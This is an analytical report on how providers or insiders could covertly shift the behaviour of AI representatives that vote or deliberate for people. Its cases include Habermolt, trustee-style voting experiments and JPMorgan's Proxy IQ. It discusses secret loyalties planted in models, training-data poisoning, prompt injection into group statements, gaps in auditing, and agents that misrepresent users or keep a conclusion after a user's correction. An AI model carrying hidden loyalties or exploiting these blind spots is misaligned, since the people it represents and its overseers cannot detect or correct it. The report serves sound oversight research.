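# Covert influence over AI representatives through control of model updates

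## What an AI representative is and who can change it

An AI representative is an AI system that states views, recommends, negotiates or votes on behalf of a particular person or group. Most existing examples are modest. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes commercial personal agents that keep working between conversations. Some of them ask the user before sending a message or making a purchase. Other projects are more political. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate for absent users, and *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI delegate that votes on each bill according to its owner's preferences.

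An AI representative acts for a represented person, and the provider is the organisation that trains or runs the underlying model. A very large number of representatives can use the same model, and providers change their models often. Whoever controls those changes could therefore alter how all these representatives act on a chosen issue at once, perhaps without any represented person noticing. A covert shift is a deliberate, undisclosed change of this kind, and the beneficiary is the actor whose interests it serves.

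### One vote and the layers under it

Suppose a town lets AI representatives vote for residents on whether to allow four-storey flats beside its railway station. Joan rents nearby and has not read the measure. In the spring she told her representative that rents were too high, and also that she would hate to lose the gardens by the station. The representative votes no. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) treats proxies that cast votes as far more speculative than proxies that advise. However, the technology behind such a vote is ordinary.

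Joan's stated views pull both ways, so something else settled the matter. It could have been any of the layers below.

| Layer | Who can change it | Reach of one change | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated views: what Joan has said about housing | Joan | One representative | The conversation itself |
| Stored memory: notes about Joan that persist between conversations | Joan, the software as it takes notes, and the company that holds the file | One, unless the company changes how the software writes everyone's notes | An older copy of the file, if the company keeps one |
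| System prompt: standing instructions that come before every conversation | The provider, or the operator (a company that builds a service on the provider's model) | Every representative on that service | An entry in an internal history that Joan does not normally see |
| Tools: web search, document readers, the ballot form | The operator, the provider, or an outside firm that runs the tool | Every representative that uses the tool | Logs at whichever company runs it |
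| Routing: the rule that picks a model for each message | The provider or operator | Every message that fits the rule | Sometimes the model's name, if the user asks |
| Weights: the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds | The provider, and anyone who gains the power to overwrite the files | Every representative on the model, across all services | A different file, and a release note if the provider writes one |

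Joan has real control over the first two rows. On Habermolt, for instance, the memory is a free-text document that carries over into every deliberation, and the user can edit it at any time. Companies control the remaining rows, and a change to any of them (a model update, in the broad sense) can alter how a representative behaves.

Small edits to a system prompt can do more than their authors expect, even though they leave the model's weights unchanged. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added an instruction to the system prompt of its programming agent, Claude Code. The instruction capped the text between tool uses at 25 words and most final answers at 100. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company removed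 the instruction on April 20.

A system prompt can also be written to work against the user. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a hypothetical platform that tells its shopping agent to favour certain sellers even when they charge more. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty in agency law, the body of law on people who act for others. The paper argues that secret instructions to an AI agent raise the same problem.

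People often forget the routing layer, which decides which model answers a message. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a set of models with a router choosing among them. A few weeks later, OpenAI began testing a router that moves sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch happens message by message and that ChatGPT names the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder pointed out that ChatGPT does not tell users otherwise. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar rule for programmers, under which automated monitors send traffic that looks like a cyberattack to a less capable model. These rules have defensible purposes, but they also mean that choosing a model by topic is already normal practice, so Joan's question about flats may not reach the model that handled her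 question about bus times.

### Delegate or trustee

How much the model's weights determine an AI representative's decisions depends on the role its designers give it. Political theory distinguishes a delegate, who does what the represented person would do, from a trustee, who judges what would be best for that person. Edmund Burke argued for the trustee in 1774, when he told the electors of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would be betraying them.

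The proxy that AI Frontiers describes is close to a delegate. It votes without consulting Joan when her past behaviour clearly indicates her position, and otherwise consults her. The model itself estimates how clear her position is, so an update that made it more confident would make the proxy consult Joan less often and cast more votes she never considered, even if the model's answers on housing stayed the same.

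A model's own opinions matter more when it acts as a trustee than as a delegate. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, used GPT-4o to write biographies of a hundred varied Americans, then had four models vote on their behalf on policies where experts disagree. As a delegate, the model predicted the person's vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well a yes and a no would serve the person. In the simpler of two versions, each option's score was α × (short-term benefit) + (1 − α) × (long-term benefit), and the higher score won. The researchers also asked each model for its default stance, without reference to any voter.

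When the trustee gave most weight to the long term, its votes drifted towards the model's default stance. GPT-4o's votes matched its own stance for 63% of the simulated voters when it acted as a delegate and 83% when it acted as a trustee. For Claude Sonnet, the figures were 57% and 72%. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. This drift can be attractive on questions where experts largely agree, because the models' defaults agreed with the experts. For example, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%.

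The voters were invented and newer models have replaced the ones in the experiment, so the exact percentages should not carry much weight. The mechanism probably carries over. If a trustee's vote depends more on the model's default stance than a delegate's does, then an update that changes that stance will change more trustee votes than delegate votes. This is an inference, because Fulay and colleagues compared prompts, not updates. A prompt change can also turn delegates into trustees without mentioning immigration or housing, so anyone reviewing prompt changes for political effects would have to test how the representatives vote as well as read the prompts.

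In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) define a representative as good if the decision process gives the participants the same expected payoffs as it would with the real person there. Differences in style don't count, which is sensible because an update that makes Joan's representative chattier does her no harm. The researchers tested the idea by fine-tuning models to stand in for members of groups of three to five, where each member can affect the outcome. In a town of 9,000 voters, one flipped vote almost never changes the result, so every representative could pass when tested alone even if a shift common to all of them decided the vote.

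### How a provider trains and releases a model

Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection, much of it from the public internet. In post-training, the provider trains the model further on smaller sets of examples and ratings, which shape how it answers, what it refuses and its tone. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and a provider can do it again after release. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. They test a promising checkpoint and load it onto the servers, sometimes for a small share of users first, without Joan having to install or approve anything.

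A single release can reach a great many people. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a new default model for ChatGPT's free users. A company may publish only a few lines about a smaller update. In its release notes for February 10, 2026, OpenAI wrote that an update to GPT-5.2 Instant would improve "response style and quality" and make the tone more measured. A reader could not tell from this whether answers about zoning had changed, and the person who wrote it may not have known.

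The stages differ in who can tamper with them. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret and unauthorised changes to AI systems, notes that an outsider can try to poison pre-training by posting text where a provider will collect it. The outsider cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Most post-training data is private, so tampering with it usually takes inside access, and Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet it less carefully. They also worry that someone could swap the finished weights for a doctored set. They propose signing each checkpoint and comparing checksums, which are short values computed from a file that change if its contents change.

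### Four changes that look alike

Suppose the town's representatives back the flats in June and oppose a nearly identical plan in October, though residents' views have not changed. Joan cannot tell from the votes alone what caused the switch. The provider may have announced a new policy on how its models weigh local objections, or someone may have made a mistake. An employee or an intruder may have altered the model without permission, or the provider's leaders may have ordered the change and kept it secret.

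Public notice deals reasonably well with announced changes and with standing preferences that a provider writes into its model spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Residents can read these, complain and perhaps switch provider. Public notice does nothing about unannounced changes or preferences left out of the spec.

Companies rely on testing, code review and gradual release to catch accidental faults, but these fail fairly often even when everyone wants them to work. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from Claude Code sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug caused the software to keep clearing it at every turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of test and use by the company's own staff. Anthropic took more than a week to find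 the cause and fixed the bug on April 10. No one was trying to hide it. A deliberate change could be harder to catch, because the person making it may know which tests the company runs.

Access controls, tamper-proof logs and signed checkpoints are meant to stop rogue employees and intruders. They make it hard for one person to replace the weights unnoticed and help identify the culprit afterwards, but they depend on management wanting to catch that person.

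That presumption fails when senior leaders give the order. Banerjee and Aarne observe that such leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud as one precedent for what concentrated power without accountability can do. If the leaders approve a doctored checkpoint, its signature will be valid, because a signature proves that the company released the file, not how the model will vote. A safeguard against leaders therefore has to be controlled by someone they do not command. Governments are the obvious candidates, but they may have their own stake in the models' answers. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that in the United States the only agencies able to check models for hidden loyalties belong to the executive branch, which also has great leverage over the AI companies.

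The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. In this report, a secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition that somebody deliberately put into the model, so preferences that emerge by accident don't count. It differs from a covert shift, which is a change in what representatives do. A hidden line in a system prompt could produce a covert shift on housing with no secret loyalty in the weights. A model could also have a secret loyalty for a year without producing a covert shift, if no vote in that time affected the beneficiary's interests.

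### Text that outsiders plant

Joan's representative also reads the text of the measure, news stories and other residents' arguments. Outsiders can hide instructions in such text, an attack known as prompt injection. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested this attack on a British experiment in which a model drafts a joint statement from the written opinions of about five people. Replacing a single opinion with a planted text changed the statement's position in 57.9% of cases for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. As a defence, filtering the inputs, restructuring the opinions and retraining the model to count positions before writing cut this to 20.2%.

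Vulnerability to planted text is a serious weakness, but it is separate from covert shifts in the model itself. A planted text affects only the representatives that read it, and it stays in the record, where an investigator can find it. After a covert shift, every input may be honest, in which case filtering inputs won't help. The two overlap when a provider trains a model on planted text, because the text then changes the weights. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on, and could afterwards get round the model's safety limits. That counts as an unauthorised model update, although the researcher never entered the company's systems.

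### Who is in a position to notice

For any change to a representative, then, there are two things to ask. Could anyone see it? And who could?

Users noticed the change first in the Claude Code episode. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo published an independent audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool uses. It showed that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first and was reasoning less deeply. Programmers had months of detailed logs and could tell good work from bad. Joan has only one vote on one measure to judge by, so if it surprises her, she cannot easily tell whether the model changed or the vote fairly reflects her mixed feelings about the gardens.

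The operator is better placed to detect a shift, since it could compare thousands of votes from before and after an update. An outside auditor might have only black-box access, which means it can send the model inputs and read its outputs. That may be enough to find a broad political slant, which Banerjee and Aarne consider straightforward to detect by asking about sensitive topics repeatedly. But the auditor would find a shift confined to flats near railway stations only if it thought to ask about them. With white-box access, an auditor could also inspect the model's weights and internal activity. The provider has the old and new weights and the history of edits between them, and it decides who else may examine them unless a law or contract requires otherwise.

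## Habermolt, where AI agents deliberate for absent users

Habermolt users have unusually good ways to check their representatives. They can read what an agent has written in their name, edit it, ask for a rewrite or withdraw it. Ordinary people should be able to catch a covert shift here if they can anywhere. Low and colleagues studied the platform in May 2026, when it held 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Their evidence on covert shifts is indirect because they did not test a malicious update. It concerns how much of an opinion the model supplies in normal use and how often anyone checks.

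### From interview to opinion

A user begins by chatting with the agent. The platform instructs the agent to match the user's tone, ask one question at a time and save anything meaningful it learns about the user's values. These notes form the agent's memory.

An agent's choice of questions can affect which opinions a user expresses. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, a July 2026 essay by Low and Duys about building the platform, gives the example of a social media ban for under-15s. A parent asked about children's mental health online leans towards the ban, but the same parent leans against it if asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. An update that changed which question comes first could therefore change what goes into the agent's memory. The parent might inspect the memory file later and find nothing wrong, because it would record what they said.

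After the interview, the agent can work alone. It looks through the open deliberations on a schedule the user sets and joins those where it judges its memory sufficient. It then writes an opinion of two to four sentences. The prompt for this step requires a clear claim in the first sentence and bans hedges such as "on the other hand". If the notes give no clear signal, the agent should say it has no clear position. Joan's notes on housing support both sides, so the model would have to decide whether they give a clear signal and, if so, which side to lead with, and Joan would find out afterwards, if at all.

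A user can also send the agent into a particular deliberation. In that case the agent interviews the user about the topic before it writes anything.

### Counting the rankings

Agents can also propose statements they predict the whole group will accept. Every agent ranks all the proposed statements, and the platform picks a winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares options in pairs. Suppose nine agents rank three statements about the flats by the station: build them, build fewer and keep half the gardens, or reject them.

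| Number of agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Build | Build fewer | Refuse |
| 3 | Build fewer | Refuse | Build |
| 2 | Refuse | Build | Build fewer |

"Build" beats "build fewer" by 6 to 3, "build fewer" beats "refuse" by 7 to 2, and "refuse" beats "build" by 5 to 4. Each option loses to another, so the head-to-head results alone give no winner.

The Schulze method breaks the circle by also counting indirect victories, which are chains of direct ones. A chain is as strong as its weakest victory. "Build" beats "refuse" indirectly, through "build fewer", with a strength of 6, the smaller of 6 and 7. That is more than the 5 votes by which "refuse" beats "build" directly. "Build" also beats "build fewer" with a strength of 6, against 5 for the chain that runs back through "refuse", so "build" wins. If two of the four agents in the top row swapped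 their first and second choices, "build fewer" would win instead.

Deliberations have no fixed end, and a new statement can arrive at any time. The software places it in the middle of every existing ranking and recalculates the winner. The agents can move it up or down later. In the meantime, the statement would hold a place in Joan's ranking that neither she nor her agent had chosen.

Low and colleagues compared this procedure with nine other ways of producing a group statement, using two language models as judges. Habermolt's winning statements best matched the agents' profiles and opinions, but scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. Statements that every agent can accept tend to be vague, which makes checking harder because users have little to object to. The judges also worked from material the agents had written, so a high score does not mean that the users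 themselves would have approved.

### How alike the opinions were

Low and colleagues measured the similarity of opinions within the same deliberation to see how well the process preserves individual views. They used cosine similarity, which compares numerical summaries of two texts. Higher values mean more similar texts, with a maximum of 1.

| How the opinion came about | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
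|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's agent wrote it alone from memory | 0.745 | 766 |
| An outside agent submitted it | 0.747 | 107 |
| The agent interviewed the user on the topic first | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote alone in one deliberation opened with the words "Technical safety governance is". All but one of the agents had a memory that the researchers counted as substantial, but the threshold was only 200 characters, or about two sentences. The model probably filled in what the users' notes left out. Copying is an unlikely explanation because the prompt for writing an opinion contains the user's notes but not other people's opinions.

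Low and colleagues argue that differences between the users cannot explain the whole gap between 0.745 and 0.649. That seems too confident with only 33 opinions in the interview group. People who choose a topic and answer questions about it probably have more distinctive views than people whose agents joined unprompted. The platform's rules about how to open an opinion also make the texts more similar in form, whichever model writes them. Similar wording does not guarantee a similar stance either, since two opinions about housing could use the same vocabulary and reach opposite conclusions.

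The figures suggest that the model contributes a considerable share of an opinion when an agent works from general notes, and that asking the user about the topic reduces that share, but they do not measure it. Storing more notes does not seem to reduce it. Agents with longer memories wrote opinions that were slightly more like everyone else's (a correlation of 0.15), though their users may have been more alike to begin with.

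The outside agents' opinions were as alike as those of the platform's own agents, even though their owners could choose any model and any prompt. This suggests that a mix of models may not restore variety, but the evidence is weak because Low and colleagues only presume that the outside agents ran on a wider range of models. The result still fits with language models' general tendency to give similar answers on such topics.

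A mix of models would also help against a covert shift, because a provider can change only its own model. Habermolt's own agents all run on one Gemini model from Google, so one update could affect them all but not outside agents that use a different model.

However, some models may influence a discussion more than others. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,947 simulated deliberations in which agents divided a budget among four priorities in AI safety. The researchers randomly assigned five models to the agents and measured how close the final budget came to what each simulated person wanted. People whose agent ran on Claude Opus 5 got more of what they wanted than people with any other model, and people with Mistral Large got less. A covert shift in an unusually persuasive model might therefore affect the outcome more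 than the model's share of the agents suggests.

### When the model's own view enters a vote

Similar wording is only a rough sign of the model's influence. The delegate-and-trustee experiment by Fulay and colleagues measured that influence more directly by comparing the votes models cast on behalf of invented Americans with each model's own default. The votes covered ten contested policies, including the minimum wage, abortion and universal healthcare, and five on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and fluoride in water. The researchers also wrote an opposite version of each policy to check the models' consistency.

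One of their examples shows how a trustee can reverse a delegate's vote. Maria is a Republican who manages an arts organisation and cares for her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude voted against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it scored a yes at 55 for her short-term interests and 70 for her long-term interests, and a no at 75 for the short term and 50 for the long term. If α is the weight on the short term, a yes scores 70 − 15α and a no scores 50 + 25α, so yes wins when α is below 0.5. Someone who changed α from 0.6 to 0.4 would flip Maria's vote without changing the model's weights or anything in her profile.

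The model's default mattered most for people who disagreed with it. On the contested policies, where the defaults leaned liberal, delegates voted with the default 19% of the time for Republican profiles, while trustees that gave most weight to the long term did so 62% of the time. Agreement changed little for independents (78% to 81%) and fell for Democrats (92% to 86%). Agreement with the default also rose more for people earning under $50,000 (54% to 76%) than for those earning over $100,000 (73% to 78%).

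The pattern had exceptions. On raising the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet's agreement with its default fell from 36% to 28% when it voted as a trustee. GPT-4o mini, also acting as a trustee, backed higher tariffs for 97% of voters, but backed low tariffs for all of them when the researchers reversed the wording. Fulay and colleagues suspect that this model was too weak to estimate people's interests reliably. Contradictions like these would also make a covert shift harder to identify, because rewording a ballot measure could change votes as much as changing the model.

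### How well a digital twin predicts its citizen

Fulay and colleagues could not check their invented voters against real ones. In the October 2026 dissertation, Gudiño-Rosero used data from real people to test digital twins, which are models that stand in for particular citizens. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 Brazilians chose between pairs of policies from a list of 67 in the candidates' programmes. Gudiño-Rosero and two co-authors fine-tuned six models on data from half of the participants, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political leaning.

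The models predicted about 70% to 77% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They usually beat a simple rule that assumes people always prefer their own candidate's proposals. All six were less accurate for conservatives than for liberals, and less accurate for people without a college education. The 2024 work used models that are now old and gave them very little information about the people they represented. A current model with a good interview would probably do better.

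Errors at anything like this rate would help hide a covert shift. If a representative gets one choice in four wrong when nobody has interfered with it, Joan can learn almost nothing about interference from a single wrong vote. A shift that mostly hurt conservatives could also be mistaken for the ordinary inaccuracy that conservatives already experience.

The dissertation's work on planted text shows another weakness. Models that write group statements were easiest to sway when the participants were evenly divided, which is also when a small influence matters most. The defence also changed the position of about 15% of statements when nobody was attacking.

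Gudiño-Rosero sets aside attacks that need deeper access, such as poisoning the training data, arguing that the security rules for critical infrastructure could in principle deal with them. That is reasonable for attacks by outsiders, but a provider already has the access. The dissertation also suggests that competition reduces the risk of manipulation because people can switch to another model. But manipulation would give people a reason to switch only if they noticed it.

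### Would users notice and correct a shift?

Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of Habermolt's own agents, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others may have read their opinions and been happy with them. Another possible explanation, from Low and Duys, is that people do not bother to check when the outcome will not change anything. A binding vote on flats beside Joan's home might lead many more people to check, though nobody has tested this.

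The best evidence for user correction is that people who did complain often caught subtle errors. Low and colleagues examined 12 exchanges in which users told their agents what was wrong, and 9 ended with a saved correction. One user changed "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure", and others added positions that the agent had left out. About half of the complaints followed an email pointing users to opinions that looked risky, so those users had help knowing where to look.

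Even a user who pays attention can trust their agent too much. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people in the UK build agents to represent their views on household energy. The participants corrected their agents' descriptions of them, tested the agents on sample questions and refined the answers. Ten of the 12 then strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. When Fell put new questions to the people and the agents separately, their answers ranged from nearly complete agreement to nearly complete disagreement.

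The errors also leaned in one direction. On a question about slowing down electric car charging when little renewable power is available, whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the person was against. No participant could have seen this pattern, because each saw only one agent. A covert shift would be just as hard for Joan to see. Fell's study had a tiny sample and used only GPT-5, and people's views on unfamiliar energy policies are unstable. But a larger sample would not remove the blind spot, because each person would still see only one agent.

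Jarrett and colleagues found something similar in their trials of AI stand-ins. When a small model without special training replaced one participant's comments, an automatic rater scored the group's final statement 13 percentage points below the best possible result. When it replaced everyone's comments, the gap grew to 30 points. They think the software that writes the statement tends to ignore comments that stand out, which limits the effect of one bad representative but doesn't help when all of them err in the same way.

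In a larger study with 746 people, Anthis and colleagues found that participants generally thought their agents represented them accurately, but 80% were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate the system to gain undue influence. After being represented by an agent in a single discussion, participants changed their preferred budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points. Some of that change may be noise and some may be honest persuasion, but either way, users' own views are an unstable baseline for checking their agents' positions.

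The model can also make an opinion hard to correct. One Habermolt user objected to an opinion favouring world government by pointing out that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent rewrote the opinion to accept the historical point but kept the conclusion, and the user gave up. In Fell's study, agents kept supporting cheaper energy tariffs for struggling households until they were told specifically that the person preferred other kinds of help. Several participants instead liked the agent's answer better than their own, and some changed their minds to match it. This may be harmless when the agent has found a better way to put someone's view. But if a provider had biased the agent, the user would come to sincerely hold the biased view.

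Habermolt sends a weekly email to bring users back. A language model compares each of the agent's recent actions with the user's stored memory, and the email features the action most likely to misrepresent the user. This is a sensible use of limited attention. But if the same model writes the opinions and judges them, one update could change both the opinions and the judgments, and the email might show Joan an opinion other than the one the update changed. A model from a separate provider would be a better judge, but neither judge would help if the agent's questions had already distorted the stored memory.

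A successful correction can update the memory and so improve future opinions, but earlier opinions in similar deliberations stay as they were unless the user finds and changes each one. This takes more work the more active the agent has been.

User corrections might be more useful for detecting covert influence than for undoing it. If Joan's town of 9,000 voters revised opinions at Habermolt's rate, about 790 people would correct something at some point. A burst of corrections about housing just after a model update would be a good reason to investigate, but to notice it, someone would have to pool the corrections and compare their dates with those of updates. Habermolt does not yet record whether a user is fixing the agent's mistake or has had a change of mind, and Low and colleagues suggest asking users. The operator would hold the answers, so an outsider would need access to them.

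## JPMorgan's Proxy IQ and AI advice on shareholder votes

AI has started to advise on shareholder votes, which elect company directors and decide mergers, so far more depends on them than on a Habermolt deliberation. Many people own shares only through a pension or an investment fund, and the firm that manages the money usually votes on their behalf, which is called proxy voting. Before each annual meeting, the company sends out a proxy statement covering board candidates, executive pay and any shareholder proposals.

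J.P. Morgan Asset Management, part of the bank JPMorgan Chase, voted on 100,672 proposals at 10,182 meetings in a single year, according to its *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). It had 31 specialists overseeing this work, about one for every 3,200 proposals. Many asset managers therefore hire a proxy adviser to research proposals, recommend votes and handle the ballots. Two advisers, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have more than 90% of the market, according to ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*.

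Regulators helped create the proxy advice business. Brian Daly, a director at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, described this history in a January 2026 speech, printed in full in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting*. In 1988, the Department of Labor treated voting as part of a pension manager's duty to clients. Managers gradually came to believe that they had to vote on everything, and hiring an adviser was the cheapest way to do it. Many now use the adviser's recommendations as their default votes, which they can override, though Daly observed that doing so always takes effort.

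### What JPMorgan changed

Romanek's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?* quotes a January 2026 Wall Street Journal report about an internal JPMorgan memo. According to the report, the bank's asset-management arm would stop using proxy advisers for votes at US companies and use an in-house AI platform, Proxy IQ, instead. The platform would manage the votes, analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and give recommendations to portfolio managers, who choose a fund's investments.

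Some commentary overstated the change. Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, wrote that the firm had cut all ties with the advisers and would rely "solely" on Proxy IQ. But J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) leave most decisions to people. Committees of senior staff approve the guidelines every year. Some guidelines fix the vote in advance, and staff must document any departure from them. On other matters, such as executive pay, staff decide case by case. Outside services still process the ballots and decide some votes, including those of certain index funds and some where JPMorgan has a conflict of interest.

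Portfolio managers can also disagree with each other. In 2025, JPMorgan split its vote on 2,198 proposals. One was Goldman Sachs's pay plan. Some managers supported it because they feared losing a senior executive, while others opposed it because the chief executive's award was not tied to performance.

Reports also differ on the amount of assets involved. ESG Today gives over $4.5 trillion, while Torrenzano and the Wall Street Journal give more than $7 trillion. Both figures overstate the value of the shares whose votes Proxy IQ could inform. At the end of 2025, the bank's combined asset and wealth management business held $7.3 trillion for clients and managed $4.9 trillion of it. The asset-management arm managed $4.3 trillion, more than half of it in bonds and cash-like investments, which carry no votes at annual meetings. It had $1.28 trillion in shares worldwide, plus some in mixed funds.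 Since Proxy IQ covers only US companies, a reasonable guess is that it informs votes on about $1 trillion in shares.

### The 2026 voting season

JPMorgan's latest annual report covers votes cast in 2025, so it cannot show what Proxy IQ changed. According to the report, investment teams stopped seeing the advisers' recommendations in 2025 and, with a few exceptions, stopped using their US research on April 1, 2026. The report describes the AI's work as assessing filings, aggregating data and summarising research.

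In *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues expected more investors to build AI models for voting. But in July, Daly complained that managers were still in "business-as-usual" mode and that none had discussed the subject substantively with the SEC since January, according to Debevoise's *Director Daly's Remarks Highlight Division of Investment Management Priorities* (2026).

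Pass-through voting, which lets a fund's investors choose from a menu of voting policies, is the better-documented change. By July 31, 2026, Vanguard's scheme had 507,000 participants with $151.3 billion, up from 82,000 with $9 billion a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*). More than 60 investors voted in line with ISS and Glass Lewis less often in the 2025/26 season (Sugue, 2026, *Diligent sees record US director support amid rifts*). Pass-through voting explains part of the wider split among investors, so this drop is weak evidence that managers are turning to AI.

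### Hall's home-built adviser

In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, political scientist Andrew Hall describes building an imitation of Proxy IQ to see how such a system might behave. He wrote a system prompt containing ISS's principles, such as accountable boards and pay that reflects performance, and gave it to Claude Sonnet 4 along with 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right prompt, the model agreed with ISS on over 90% of them.

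Agreement shifted noticeably with small changes to the prompt, such as whether it emphasised "long-term shareholder value" or "stakeholder accountability". Hall gives no figures for these shifts, and with 35 proposals a single changed answer moves the rate by almost three percentage points. If Hall picked the best prompt by checking it against the same 35 proposals, the 90% agreement rate would probably be somewhat lower on new ones. Hall could also change some recommendations by rewording the proposals, so whoever writes the proposals could manipulate the advice.

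Hall concludes that JPMorgan cannot avoid ideology by switching to AI, because someone has to decide which principles the system follows. That seems right, and the person who revises the instructions has as much influence as the person who first wrote them. JPMorgan's committees approve public guidelines, but many of these leave staff to judge each case on its merits. For an AI to help with those cases, someone must tell it what to look for or leave the choice to the model.

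The instructions matter even if the AI only summarises. In 2025, Tesla proposed a pay plan that could give its chief executive up to $1 trillion if the company met every target, including a sixfold rise in its market value. The first market-value target required growth of only 7% a year over ten years, and a single instalment was worth over $15 billion. JPMorgan's staff met Tesla four times and voted for the plan. A summary could make the plan look demanding by opening with the sixfold rise, or generous by opening with the 7%. A portfolio manager who checked the facts would find no mistake in either version.

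### A representative for every shareholder

Proxy IQ serves a manager who votes for millions of people with different views. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each investor in a fund an AI representative. It would learn the investor's preferences from questions and interviews, then estimate how likely the investor is to support a given proposal. The fund would add up these estimates, weighted by each investor's share of the money.

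The proposal leaves open whether to round each estimate to a plain yes or no first. Suppose a fund has three investors.

| Investor | Share of the fund | Estimated chance of a yes | Weighted estimate | Weighted vote after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| C | 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.54 | 0.40 |

If the fund casts all its shares with the majority, rounding changes its vote from yes to no. Someone at the fund could therefore reverse the vote by choosing whether to round, without changing the model or any investor's preferences. If the fund instead split its shares in proportion to the total, rounding would have a smaller effect, lowering the yes share from 54% to 40%.

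Fulay and colleagues describe two ways to build the representatives. In one, a shared model reads a description of each investor's preferences. In the other, the fund fine-tunes separate models on individual investors' past choices. Fine-tuning may be more accurate, but it may work badly on subjects missing from the training data. It would also give only limited protection against a covert shift, because one organisation would probably run all the training and start from the same base model.

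| Design | Who could change the votes or advice | Reach of one change | What an investor could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu of voting policies | Whoever writes the policy | Everyone who chose it | The policy and the votes |
| Proxy IQ | JPMorgan, and any outside company that supplies the model | Advice on all US votes it covers | JPMorgan's guidelines and votes |
| Shared model with individual preferences | The fund, its contractor or the model's provider | Every investor's representative | Their own preferences, the vote and the stated reasons |
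| Models fine-tuned for individuals | Whoever runs the training, or the base model's provider | One representative, or all of them through the shared base | The same as with a shared model |

Fulay and colleagues call AI representatives "incorruptible", which is too generous, because the people who maintain a model can take bribes even if the model doesn't. The researchers do warn about manipulation and capture, and recommend auditable systems under decentralised control. They also want investors to receive each decision with reasons and to correct their representatives. Habermolt's users seldom made such corrections, and investors with hundreds of votes a year might make even fewer. In Vanguard's first pilot, only 2% of eligible investors chose a policy.

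The paper's more ambitious idea is a representative that votes as the investor would with more time and knowledge. Researchers can test predictions of how investors would vote now by asking them, but they can't easily test predictions of how those investors would vote if they were better informed. A biased provider could therefore attribute any surprising vote to deeper study.

### If the instructions changed between two meetings

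Suppose someone altered Proxy IQ's instructions between two annual meetings in May, so that its advice became more favorable to large pay packages. JPMorgan's clients would find the voting guidelines, which the firm usually updates by April 1, unchanged. They could also look up the votes, which J.P. Morgan Asset Management publishes. The companies would know the results of their own meetings and what JPMorgan's staff had told them. Neither group could tell from this information whether a portfolio manager had changed their mind or the AI had given different advice.

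Regulators could ask for more information. The guidelines list the records that JPMorgan keeps, including every vote and any document its staff created that was material to a decision. The list does not mention AI instructions or model versions, and it is unclear whether an AI-written summary counts as a document created by staff. The list isn't exhaustive, so JPMorgan may keep all three.

The law sets out a general principle but no specific test. The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, issued in December 2026, restates that managers must vote in clients' best interests and disclose all material facts about the relationship, including conflicts of interest. A secret instruction to favour a particular company would surely breach that duty. It is much less clear whether an ordinary rewording is material. In the speech that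 CLS Blue Sky Blog printed, Daly encouraged managers to try AI, but said that people must review its output and that managers must consider transparency and auditability when using it.

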